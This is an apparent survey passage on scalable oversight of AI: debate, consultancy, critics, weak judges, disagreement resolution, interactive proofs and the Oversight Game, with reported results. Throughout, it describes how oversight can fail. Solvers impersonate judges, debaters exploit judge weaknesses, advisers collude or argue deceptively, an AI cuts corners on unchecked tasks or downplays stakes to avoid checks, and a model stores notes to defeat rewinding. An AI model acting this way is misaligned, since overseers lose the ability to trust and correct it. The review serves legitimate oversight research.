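According to a follow-up comment under Arcadia Alignment's post, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques had a large effect, but picking the harshest critiques had very little, except on programming questions with rebuttals. This resembles the image experiment, where averaging over random evidence did nearly as well as having an opponent select it.

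On some programming questions a stronger critic did help, usually by finding an input on which the program fails. But a counterexample can persuade the judge even when it contains a mistake. One program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right after reading a critique that also calculated 6, and a 0% chance after reading one that gave the value as 4. The correct value is 5, so the judge was right to reject the program but didn't notice the mistake in the critique.

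The finding that an ordinary critic is enough conflicts with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, in which debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. Best-of-*n* can only select from answers the model would already give, whereas under reinforcement learning the solver can learn new habits, such as impersonating the judge, that a frozen critic never learns to attack. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a stronger critic might help once the solver has learned to exploit an ordinary one.

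Best-of-*n* isn't especially cheap at this scale. Generating the debates cost about $500 per question, or roughly $14,000 for all 28, while the Qwen3 project estimated $250 for a training run of 100 steps. But best-of-*n* works on commercial models that outsiders can't freely train.

### How wrong verdicts spread through training

Tighter limits on evidence usually lead to more wrong verdicts, and in training the debaters also learn the wrong lesson from each one. Lechner and colleagues study how much harm this can do. In their model, the debaters see a series of questions and learn from the judge's verdicts without ever seeing the true answers. They don't know the judge's rule in advance, so they have to work out which arguments the judge accepts as well as which answers are right.

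Suppose the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes in total when the judge is perfect. If the judge instead gives *k* wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes in debate can grow in proportion to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels cause about *k* mistakes plus a smaller amount. With *d* = 10 and *k* = 100, that is a little over 100 mistakes in ordinary learning, compared with on the order of 1,000 in debate. A suitable learning method keeps the average number of mistakes in debate at or below 16 × *d* × *k*.

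This is a worst case, in which the errors occur in the cases where they do the most harm. The Qwen3 solver improved even with a judge that rejected most correct solutions, so real training can tolerate many errors of some kinds. But debaters who search for the judge's weaknesses shift its errors towards the more harmful cases, as the strongest consultant did with the frozen image judge.

Lechner and colleagues also construct a case where opposed debaters, each minimising its own worst-case losses, can be wrong on half of all questions, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest that developers try training debaters to cooperate. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the true answers. Developers who don't know those answers can reward only the verdict, and two debaters who gain from the same verdict could cooperate to fool the judge.

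## Whether an opponent helps a weak judge more than one adviser or one critic

A debate needs a second model and gives the judge more to read, so it is worth using only if simpler arrangements do worse. In the simplest, the judge works alone, either answering the question or grading a stronger model's answer. In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer. A critic can instead comment once on the answer, with no further discussion. In a full debate, both sides can reply to each other.

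### Debate against the judge alone

The broadest early comparison is Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study of weak AI judges, which used 128 two-answer questions from each of nine sets. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the adviser, and four models of varying strength played the judge. Debate beat consultancy, the single-adviser setup, on every kind of task, but its advantage over the judge answering alone depended on the task and the judge.

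| Judge | Debaters could see an article the judge couldn't | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | debate no better | debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | debate better | debate slightly better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | debate better | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | debate better | debate worse |

Debate helped most when it gave the judge facts from an article the judge couldn't see. Even then, every judge did better by reading the article, so a judge with time to read it should probably do that instead.

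On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. The other two judges were weaker than the debaters by a realistic margin, and debate helped them little or not at all. The test may understate what debate can do, because developers train models mostly to answer questions and less often to judge disputes.

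### Why a wrong adviser makes debate look good

In these consultancies the adviser defended the wrong answer exactly half the time. A judge who always believed the adviser would therefore score 50%, however much the adviser knew, whereas in a debate one side always argues for the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that beating such a baseline shows only that hearing two sides is better than hearing either a good adviser or a bad one at random.

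In the COVID-19 study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people were right after 70.1% of debates and 60.0% of consultancies. Each task took about 11 minutes on average. The published figures for the 448 consultancies imply that people were right 84% of the time when the adviser defended the true answer and 37% of the time when it defended the false one.

If people responded in the same way to an adviser who was right more often, consultancy would match debate once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. If the adviser was right 90% of the time, people would be right about 79% of the time, nine points better than after a debate. The debate figure wouldn't change, because a debate always has one debater on each side.

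This doesn't make consultancy safer. When the adviser was wrong, people accepted its answer 63% of the time, but they accepted the false answer in only 30% of debates. Consultancy's high accuracy in this calculation depends on the adviser's honesty, which is what a supervisor is supposed to check.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked only at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. They compared these with debates in which one side did the same and an opponent argued for the other answer. The judge was more accurate with consultancy on questions with a hidden article, and about equally accurate with either method on the rest. But when the stronger model had chosen wrongly, the judge caught the mistake much more often with an opponent. The judge also rejected somewhat more of the right answers in debate.

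### What a single critique adds

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, avoids the problem of the forced adviser. One model writes a solution, and a copy of the same model acts as critic, saying whether it agrees with the solution and why. The judge then marks the solution as correct or incorrect. In the consultancy version, the solver defends its own solution and there is no critic.

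The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples and produce an exact grid. Hidden tests or grids determined which solutions were correct.

The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. If three quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything scores 75% on accuracy but only 43% on macro-F1. The last column below shows macro-F1 with debate minus macro-F1 with consultancy, in points.

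| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Gain from debate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 74% / 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
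| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

On the three pairs that gained, the judge's rate of approving wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rate of rejecting correct ones stayed roughly the same. This is useful for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the solver to repeat the mistake.

For the first pair, the researchers also tried a simpler prompt and a stronger judge. The table shows macro-F1 for all four arrangements.

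| What the judge reads besides the problem | 35B judge | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| Solution and two speeches defending it | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 |
| Solution and one critique | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Full debate, with two rounds of speeches by both sides | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 |

A full debate gave the judge much more to read than a single critique but didn't measurably improve accuracy. Across the three pairs that gained, the two versions led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time. More text from the solver's side didn't replace a critic. When a second adviser independently wrote and defended its own solution, the 35B judge's score didn't change significantly, and the 4B judge's score fell by 5.6 points.

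How much debate helps depends on how well the judge does without a critic. Several instructions to be sceptical in the original prompt apparently made the 35B judge worse at assessing a solution when it heard from only one side. Removing them cut debate's advantage over consultancy from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the consultancy score rose. Replacing the judge with a copy of the debaters' model cut the advantage to 3.3 points for the same reason. The puzzle tests used only the original prompt, so those gains could also shrink with the simpler one.

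Rebuttals may matter more in training, where the solver and critic keep learning how to win. In the Google DeepMind runs, Kenton and colleagues needed a rebuttal to restore most of the solver's accuracy after they weakened the judge.

### Checking a critique or taking its word

A short critique can help a judge who couldn't have written it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's informal account of the same experiments, describes a problem about building a tree (a branching network) with *n* points. A point and everything below it form a subtree, and the sizes of all the subtrees must add up to a given number *s*. The solver's program rejected a request as impossible only if *s* was less than *n*.

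Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and one easy case, found nothing wrong, and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when all the other points hang directly from the top one. With three points, the total is at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, yet the program treated a requested total of 3 as possible. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced this input, and rejected the program.

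In another case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero, but the judge, gpt-oss-20B, still got the verdict wrong. The judge drew up a table of test cases in which the program handled zero with a special rule, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. The program had no such rule and would have printed 4.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to the first judge treating the critique as a claim to check, while the second treated it as testimony to summarise. How much testimony should change a judge's confidence depends on the critic's reliability. Suppose a judge is 60% confident that a solution is correct, and the critic condemns 30% of correct solutions and 80% of wrong ones. An objection should lower the judge's confidence to 36%. If the critic condemns everything, the judge should stay at 60%. But an input on which the program demonstrably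 fails proves the solution wrong, whoever supplied it. The judge needs only one query to check that input because the critic has already chosen it.

The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judges had done some checking of their own. For the three pairs that gained, the rate was between 78% and 100% in every arrangement. When the judge saw a critique as well as the solution, the rate fell from 67% to 16% for gpt-oss-20B and from 61% to 25% for Qwen3-4B. These two judges seem to have done less checking because they had a critique.

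Checking helps only if the judge can do it well. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that asking judges to reason before ruling made no difference or reduced accuracy. They suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better arguments.

Elasky and colleagues describe the results as evidence of a capability threshold, below which a judge gains nothing from debate. On programming, the judge that gained could solve 65% of the problems alone, and the two that didn't could solve 59% and 52%. But Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13% of the puzzles and still gained 14 points, so the solve rate can't serve as a general threshold.

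In Elasky and colleagues' more precise explanation, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. Neither condition held for either of the pairs that gained nothing, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In principle, a critic with no overall advantage could still help by pointing out a mistake the judge had missed, as the critic tried to do with the zero input. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on debate.

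The results also don't show how much the judges' checking contributed. On the three pairs that gained, judges who read a critique scored within three points of the critic, so copying the critic's opinion would have worked about as well. This critic was free to agree and had no reward for winning. The verdicts of the Qwen3 critic that learned to condemn every solution would be useless to a judge, who would have to rely on the claims they could check.

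On some tasks, a critic can refute a step in the solution without giving the judge much evidence about whether the answer is correct. In trial debates about mathematics problems, for example, solvers often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense.

### People and AI models as judges

Most of these judges were AI models, partly because they are cheaper and faster than people. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported that debate helps people correct their judgements but doesn't reliably help weaker AI models. Their experiments with people had 507 participants and covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, for a total of about 600 words at most.

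The rise in people's accuracy after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028), is weaker evidence than it looks. The debate group started below chance, so its accuracy would also have risen towards 50% if people had given up wrong beliefs and guessed. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group, so its final accuracy was only about 1.5 standard errors above chance. It was also about 1.2 standard errors above the final accuracy of the consultancy group, which had about 80 people and went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

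The AI judges varied widely.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | no |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | no (*p* = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

Apart from Gemma-3-4B, the models were still far more accurate than people after the debate. They had less to gain because they probably knew many of the facts from training. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a false view of the topic, to make them more like misinformed people. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2% and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1% to 8.1%. However, the prompt told the models to answer from the assigned view but also to revise it if the arguments were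 strong enough. A model that kept its answer may just have been following the first instruction.

In the COVID-19 study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people and AI judges were much closer in accuracy. GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates and people after 70.1%. On the same debates, GPT-4o agreed with only 67.9% of people's verdicts, compared with the 58% expected from two judges who are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. It was therefore a poor predictor of which debates would mislead a person. Giving it the human judges' age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs raised its accuracy to as much as 78.5% but did not increase its agreement with their verdicts.

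So an experiment that uses a small model in place of a person is mainly evidence about small models. Debate may still work with people if it fails with Gemma-3-4B, and helping Gemini 3 Flash doesn't guarantee that it will help people. This isn't a problem if the supervisor will be an AI model and the experiment uses that model or a similar one. If the supervisor will be a person, researchers need to run at least some of the same debates with people. They should also choose questions whose answers the AI judge can't already know, as Marcellino did with the invented continents.

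### Estimates for larger gaps in ability

All these experiments use current models, but supervisors will need to oversee much stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often oversight would succeed as the gap in ability between supervisor and model grows. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. In a fair game, a player with a 400-point lead should win about 10 times out of 11.

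They gave each model separate ratings as a judge and as a debater, and plotted both against its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. On questions that test for common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better as debaters. The fitted lines imply that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time at a 400-point gap. The estimates for three other games were much lower:

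- 13.5% for Mafia, in which a group has to find a disguised enemy
- 10.0% for finding malicious code hidden in a program
- 9.4% for stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario

Debate leads mostly because its rules make success by chance more likely than in the other games. A judge who tosses a coin gets half of all debates right, while random play almost never wins the other games. The estimate for debate is only 1.7 points better than guessing.

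The 51.7% figure from Engels and colleagues is also for a chain of oversight, not a single debate between a weak judge and much stronger debaters. In the chain, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every link has to succeed, so two links that each succeed 72% of the time give about 52% overall. The calculation assumes that the fitted lines stay straight at higher levels of ability, that the links fail independently, and that users' votes are a good measure of general ability. It also relies on models that were prompted to deceive. With so many assumptions, the 51.7% isn't much use as a forecast. The finding that better judges help more than better debaters hurt is more useful, although it didn't hold on one of the four sets of questions.

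### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They imagine a protocol in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on simple mathematics questions, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. The judge would therefore be over 90% accurate without supervising anything, and the protocol would not penalize a model that started lying.

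They propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. The agent score difference is

log(*p*ₜ) − log(*p*ᶠ),

where *p*ₜ is the probability the judge gives to the AI's answer when the AI defends the true one, and *p*ᶠ is the same probability when it defends the false one. If the judge believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. For the trusting judge, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

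This measure doesn't depend on how often the adviser is right, so it avoids the problem with the forced adviser. A simplified version, using verdicts instead of probabilities, can be calculated for the COVID-19 study. In consultancies, people accepted the adviser's answer 84% of the time when it was true and 63% when it was false, so honesty raised the adviser's success rate by 21 percentage points. In debates, the honest side won 70% of the time and the dishonest side 30%, a difference of 40 points. Debate rewarded honesty about twice as strongly as consultancy did, even though consultancy would have been more accurate with a mostly honest adviser.

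Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They replaced the logarithms with a quadratic score, so the result is twice the gap between the two probabilities, with a maximum of 2.

| Arrangement | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument from one adviser | 1.23 |
| Adviser who also answers the judge's questions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
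| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

The score for the judge alone measures how much an AI would gain from telling the truth if it were rewarded only for agreeing with what the judge already believed. This score is high because the judge could answer most of these questions without help, so debate had little room to improve on it.

Letting the judge question the adviser greatly reduced the reward for honesty. The researchers conclude that conversation makes this judge easier to manipulate, which is a bad sign for any design in which the judge uses its few questions on an adviser without an opponent. But the two advisers also had different prompts. The adviser that took questions was told that it didn't matter whether its answer or arguments were correct, and that its sole goal was to convince the judge. The adviser that made just one argument had the same prompt as the debaters, which required a strong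 case for the assigned answer whether or not the model thought it was true, but didn't say that the arguments could be incorrect. A fair test would use the same prompt for both advisers.

The measure also depends on how well a model can imitate a dishonest one when prompted. In addition, an average can hide rare failures. An AI that gains from honesty on 99 questions might still gain from lying on the hundredth, and if that question is whether a piece of code is safe to run, a single lie could cause harm. The researchers therefore suggest looking at the lowest scores as well as the average.

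## Other ways to save the judge's effort

A debate judge has to weigh two cases, each written by a capable system to be persuasive. Researchers have proposed several ways to spare the judge this work, but without an opponent that gains by exposing errors, these methods need something else to keep the stronger system honest.

### Advisers who try to agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two advisers who are free to change their minds. Each answers a question independently. If their answers differ, they look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. The judge then reads the exchange and answers without asking any questions.

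The tests used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions from collections such as GPQA (graduate-level science) and the harder Humanity's Last Exam. On each question, the advisers disagreed and exactly one was right. The table shows the percentage of right answers, averaged over the question sets and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
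|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Separate arguments from both advisers | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger adviser's own answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution clearly beat debate, but debate did no better here than choosing between the two answers at random. Accepting the stronger adviser's answer would have worked slightly better than either method, provided the supervisor knew which adviser was stronger.

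Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different strengths, using the first pair of advisers. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges, but was 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger groups. They suggest that a strong judge can analyse a complicated debate and learn from the conflict, while a weak judge finds it easier to verify an agreed answer.

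"Verify" may overstate what the judge does. When the advisers agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The result of disagreement resolution therefore depends almost entirely on the advisers. A better judge has little effect on it but does improve debate.

The advisers didn't always switch answers for good reasons. The published figures imply that GPT-4o switched on 87% of the turns when it was wrong and 86% of the turns when it was right. Kimi K2 Thinking switched more selectively, on 48% of the turns when it was wrong and 27% when it was right, which may help explain why the second pair did better.

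Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap". The danger is probably greater than their test shows, because they excluded questions on which both advisers started with the same answer. Two advisers who share an error from the start have no disagreement to resolve, and copies of one model are especially likely to share errors.

The method also assumes that the advisers are honest. Jiang and colleagues say that debate is similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but this seems too pessimistic. An honest debater keeps arguing whatever the other side does, but a dishonest adviser can talk an honest one out of the right answer, leaving nobody to warn the judge. Collusion is also easier for advisers, who would only have to agree, than for debaters, whose opposed rewards discourage it.

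### Random checks on a single model

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses one adviser instead of two. An interactive proof is an exchange in which a weak checker tests a claim made by a powerful party it doesn't trust. In the paper, a person questions a model about a fixed claim for a limited number of rounds. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if a check fails or the rounds run out. A clarifying question uses up a round but doesn't count as evidence, because it has no known chance of exposing a false claim.

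One example is a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If one requirement fails, each check has a 1% chance of landing on it. Suppose the organiser also carries out only 90% of checks correctly. A bad schedule then passes a check with probability at most

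1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991.

Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the schedule by 1/0.991. To keep the chance of ever accepting a bad schedule below 5%, the organiser waits until the evidence reaches 20, which takes 332 passed checks. With a budget of 20 rounds, a bad schedule could pass every check 83% of the time. The organiser can spend half the rounds on entries that look suspicious, but the same guarantee then takes about twice as many checks.

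The 5% guarantee holds even if the model lies, because the model can't control which requirement the organiser picks. But it takes many random checks to find a rare error that a debate opponent could point to.

More checks also make it more likely that a good schedule is rejected. If the organiser makes a mistake on 10% of checks and every mistake leads to rejection, a good schedule passes five checks 59% of the time and 20 checks only 12%.

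Small checks can still beat one big check if they are much easier to do. In another example, a person checks a claimed product of two matrices (grids of numbers). Redoing the whole multiplication would catch every error if the person made no mistakes. Freivalds' test, a shortcut, multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. It misses a wrong product at most half the time. The targets were to accept at most 5% of wrong products and reject at most 10% of right ones. With the assumed rates of human error, five shortcut tests meet both targets, accepting 3.3% of wrong products and rejecting 8.9% of right ones. The full multiplication fails the first target because it accepts 6.2% of wrong products. But it meets both if its assumed mental load is halved, so the example shows only under what conditions small checks could help.

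The accompanying simulations used only AI models, and the judge chose its own questions instead of following the rules above. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. On GPQA, it accepted 67% of right first answers and 15% of wrong ones without the answer changing. On Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones, so its approval didn't help identify right answers on these harder questions. A stronger pair of models did better on the same exam, where the judge accepted 74% of right answers and 37% of wrong ones.

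### Protocols that need only a few human judgements

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) looks for ways to verify the result of a computation that relies on many human judgements by using only a few of them. In one protocol, the AI runs the computation and records every human answer it relied on. It then sends a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so it can't change an entry later without being caught. After the AI proves that its result follows from the record, the judge picks entries at random and asks a human whether they are right.

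This works if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the answers are wrong. A false result then requires a larger fraction of wrong answers, so random checks can find one. The protocol makes 2/ε checks. For a computation that tolerates 10% wrong answers, that is 20 checks, and the chance that they all miss the errors is at most 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The number of checks doesn't grow with the computation, so 20 are enough for a thousand human judgements or a million.

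Chen and colleagues show that the judge needs only one query if a low-degree polynomial describes the source of the answers. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points, so a check at one random point will almost certainly expose a false record. A database can be written as such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to do the same for human judgement.

No such protocol works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check every answer. This is a problem for Chen and colleagues' motivating example, a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. One bad clause in 1,000 should change the verdict, but a single false answer can hide it. They suggest asking several people about each clause and taking the majority view. With five people per clause, however, three false answers out of 5,000 would still hide the bad clause,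 and the judge would need well over a thousand random checks for a two-thirds chance of finding a false answer.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work further by rewinding the model, which a supervisor can't do to a person. The judge saves the model's state, asks a question, and restores the saved state before asking the next. Because the model doesn't remember its first answer, it can't adjust the second to fit. Rewinding replaces the cryptographic fingerprint, so the guarantee doesn't depend on any cryptography being secure.

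One test of this method used a six-pixel digit classifier like the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. A program asked the classifier about up to 67 million random views of an image and took a majority vote. Whether the program used 256 views or 67 million, the judge needed only about 76 queries to verify the result with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false one. So few queries were enough because about 30% of the votes would have had to change to reverse the result.

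Guan and colleagues concede that the judge could have estimated this majority without the AI's help by sampling about as many views. They designed the protocol for more complicated computations but have not tested it on them. They also chose images with fairly clear majorities and did not count the work of saving and restoring the model. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the judge doesn't rewind, which could be hard to rule out for an AI agent with access to files or the internet.

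### Checkable answers and smaller questions

In prover-verifier games, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions that a weaker model (the verifier) checks. In Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 version, training encourages solutions that the verifier can assess accurately, while a "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that look convincing. People with little time also found the resulting solutions easier to check. The training saves the judge effort on each answer and doesn't limit how many questions the judge may ask.

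It isn't clear whether solutions will stay this easy to check as problems get harder. To help answer this, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) compiles solutions in fields such as medicine, mathematics and programming, in which experts have marked the errors. Researchers can use them to test whether a verifier rejects a solution for the right reason. Some of the programming examples contain an argument that correctly concludes a program is flawed but misidentifies the error. A verifier that learns from such arguments may do well on familiar problems but fail on new ones.

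Recursive decomposition breaks a hard question into easier ones until a person or a trusted model can answer each part. Iterated amplification, a 2018 proposal by Christiano and colleagues, combines the answers and uses them to train a stronger model. Each judgement is small, but the number can grow quickly. Splitting each question into ten parts, four times over, produces 10,000 small questions. Debate avoids this growth by following only the disputed part.

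Mistakes on individual steps also add up. In a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and their combined verdict was unreliable. Later work such as prover-estimator debate therefore combines decomposition with an opponent.

### An AI that chooses when to ask

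*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) lets the AI decide when to involve a human. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. A control layer added to the system chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust or check. The human can change or stop the action only if the layer asks and the human checks.

Both players receive the same payoff, which falls when an unsafe action goes ahead, when the AI asks, and when the human checks. In a simulated world with patches of lava, the penalties were 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and checking. The payoffs for one step, leaving out a small penalty that applies to every step, are as follows.

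| AI | Human | Proposed action is unsafe | Proposed action is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| acts | trusts | −50 | 0 |
| acts | checks | −50.1 | −0.1 |
| asks | trusts | −50.1 | −0.1 |
| asks | checks | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The best plan is for the AI to ask and the human to check when the action is unsafe, and otherwise for the AI to act and the human to trust it. But they could also get stuck with the AI acting and the human trusting it when the action is unsafe, because neither gains by changing alone. With these numbers they can easily escape, since the human gains by checking once the AI asks in more than 0.2% of unsafe cases.

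The main theorem concerns an AI that switches from asking to acting in one situation. If the switch doesn't lower the AI's own expected payoff, it can't lower the human's either. This requires two conditions. The game must be a Markov potential game, in which the two expected payoffs have the form

AI's payoff = Φ + a part the AI can't affect,

human's payoff = Φ + a part the human can't affect.

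The function Φ is the same for both players. The second condition, called the ask-burden assumption, is that the human's separate part doesn't fall when the AI asks less. This could fail for supervisors who value being consulted for its own sake. If both conditions hold, a switch that doesn't hurt the AI can't lower Φ, so it can't hurt the human.

Giving both players the same payoff satisfies both conditions but makes the theorem almost trivial, because whatever is good for one player is good for the other. Making sure that the AI really has this goal is the difficult part. Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result for payoffs that differ slightly. If each player's private interests add or subtract up to 0.1 per step, and each step counts 99% as much as the one before, the human could lose up to 40. That is nearly as much as the penalty for an unsafe action, so the guarantee is weak even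 for small differences.

They also tested the game on simulated tasks in which an AI assistant uses tools, for example to give guests access to a smart lock. One 30-billion-parameter language model learned the role of the AI, and another, trained separately, learned the role of the human. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human checked at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. These are good results, but the designers had decided in advance which steps were risky, and no real person took part.

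A debate judge who incurs a penalty for each question can weigh it against their own uncertainty, but an AI that incurs a penalty for asking a human has to recognise that its own action might be unsafe. With the penalties above, asking and checking are worthwhile if the chance of harm is over 0.4%. An AI that underestimates its risks tenfold would ask only when the real chance was over 4%.

An overconfident judge also asks too few questions, but still hears both debaters before deciding, whereas an overconfident AI acts without asking and the human can't intervene. If the AI's goals differ from the human's, it already has a reason to avoid supervision, and a penalty for asking gives it another. Overman and Bayati rule out forced intervention so that they can study when an AI will defer voluntarily. A real system would be safer if the human could also make random checks that the AI couldn't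 refuse.

### Spending checks where they matter

When nobody can check everything, a simple way to estimate the value of a check is to multiply the chance of an error by the loss it would cause and by the chance that the check would catch it. If a check costs $20 of an expert's time, it is worth making when this estimate exceeds $20.

| Task | Chance of error | Loss from an error | Chance of catching it | Value of the check |
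|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine email | 10% | $50 | 80% | $4 |
| Large payment | 1% | $10,000 | 80% | $80 |
| Simple program | 5% | $1,000 | 80% | $40 |
| Research finding | 30% | $1,000 | 5% | $15 |

The expert should check the payment and the program. The research finding is the most likely to be wrong, but the expert would rarely spot the mistake. For tasks like this, it may be better to use a critic or an opponent who can find the mistake and show it to the expert.

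An AI that knows which tasks nobody checks can cut corners on those, so it makes sense to check a few of them at random. The AI also shouldn't be the only one to estimate the stakes, because it could avoid checks by calling a task unimportant.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust how cautious an AI agent has to be instead of how often someone checks it. Several weaker overseers score each proposed action and a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. The agent loses points in proportion to how much the action's scores differ from the fallback's. This penalty tightens after a harmful action and loosens after a harmless one. For a target of 5% harmful actions, a harmful action tightens it 19 times as much as a harmless one loosens it, so the long-run rate settles at or below the target.

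The rates closely matched the targets in a coding test with a deliberately misaligned agent and in a set of text-based games. But the overseers still have to score every action, so the method doesn't reduce the number of checks. It also learns from harm that has already happened, so it suits frequent small harms better than a single disaster.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who asks | Cost of a query | Main assumption | Best evidence |
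|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement resolution | Advisers challenge each other | No charge, at most five turns | Advisers are honest and know when they are unsure | 62% right, compared with 49% for debate, with weak judges |
| Questioning one model | A person | One round of a fixed budget | Each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, and people check reliably | Proofs, and mixed simulations without people |
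| Protocols with few human judgements | A program that consults a human | One human judgement | A few wrong answers can't change the result | Proofs, and about 76 queries instead of up to 67 million in an image test |
| Prover-verifier games | A weaker model checks the solution | No separate charge | Solutions stay checkable as problems get harder | People short of time found the solutions easier to check |
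| Recursive decomposition | People or models answer each part | One small judgement | Judges get nearly every part right | Unreliable combined verdicts in a 2020 experiment |
| Oversight Game | The AI asks a human | A charge for asking and another for checking | The AI and the human have nearly the same goals | The AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, with a simulated human |
| Adjustable caution | Overseers score every action | No charge or limit | Someone notices each harmful action, and a safe fallback exists | Rates of harmful actions close to the target in two tests |
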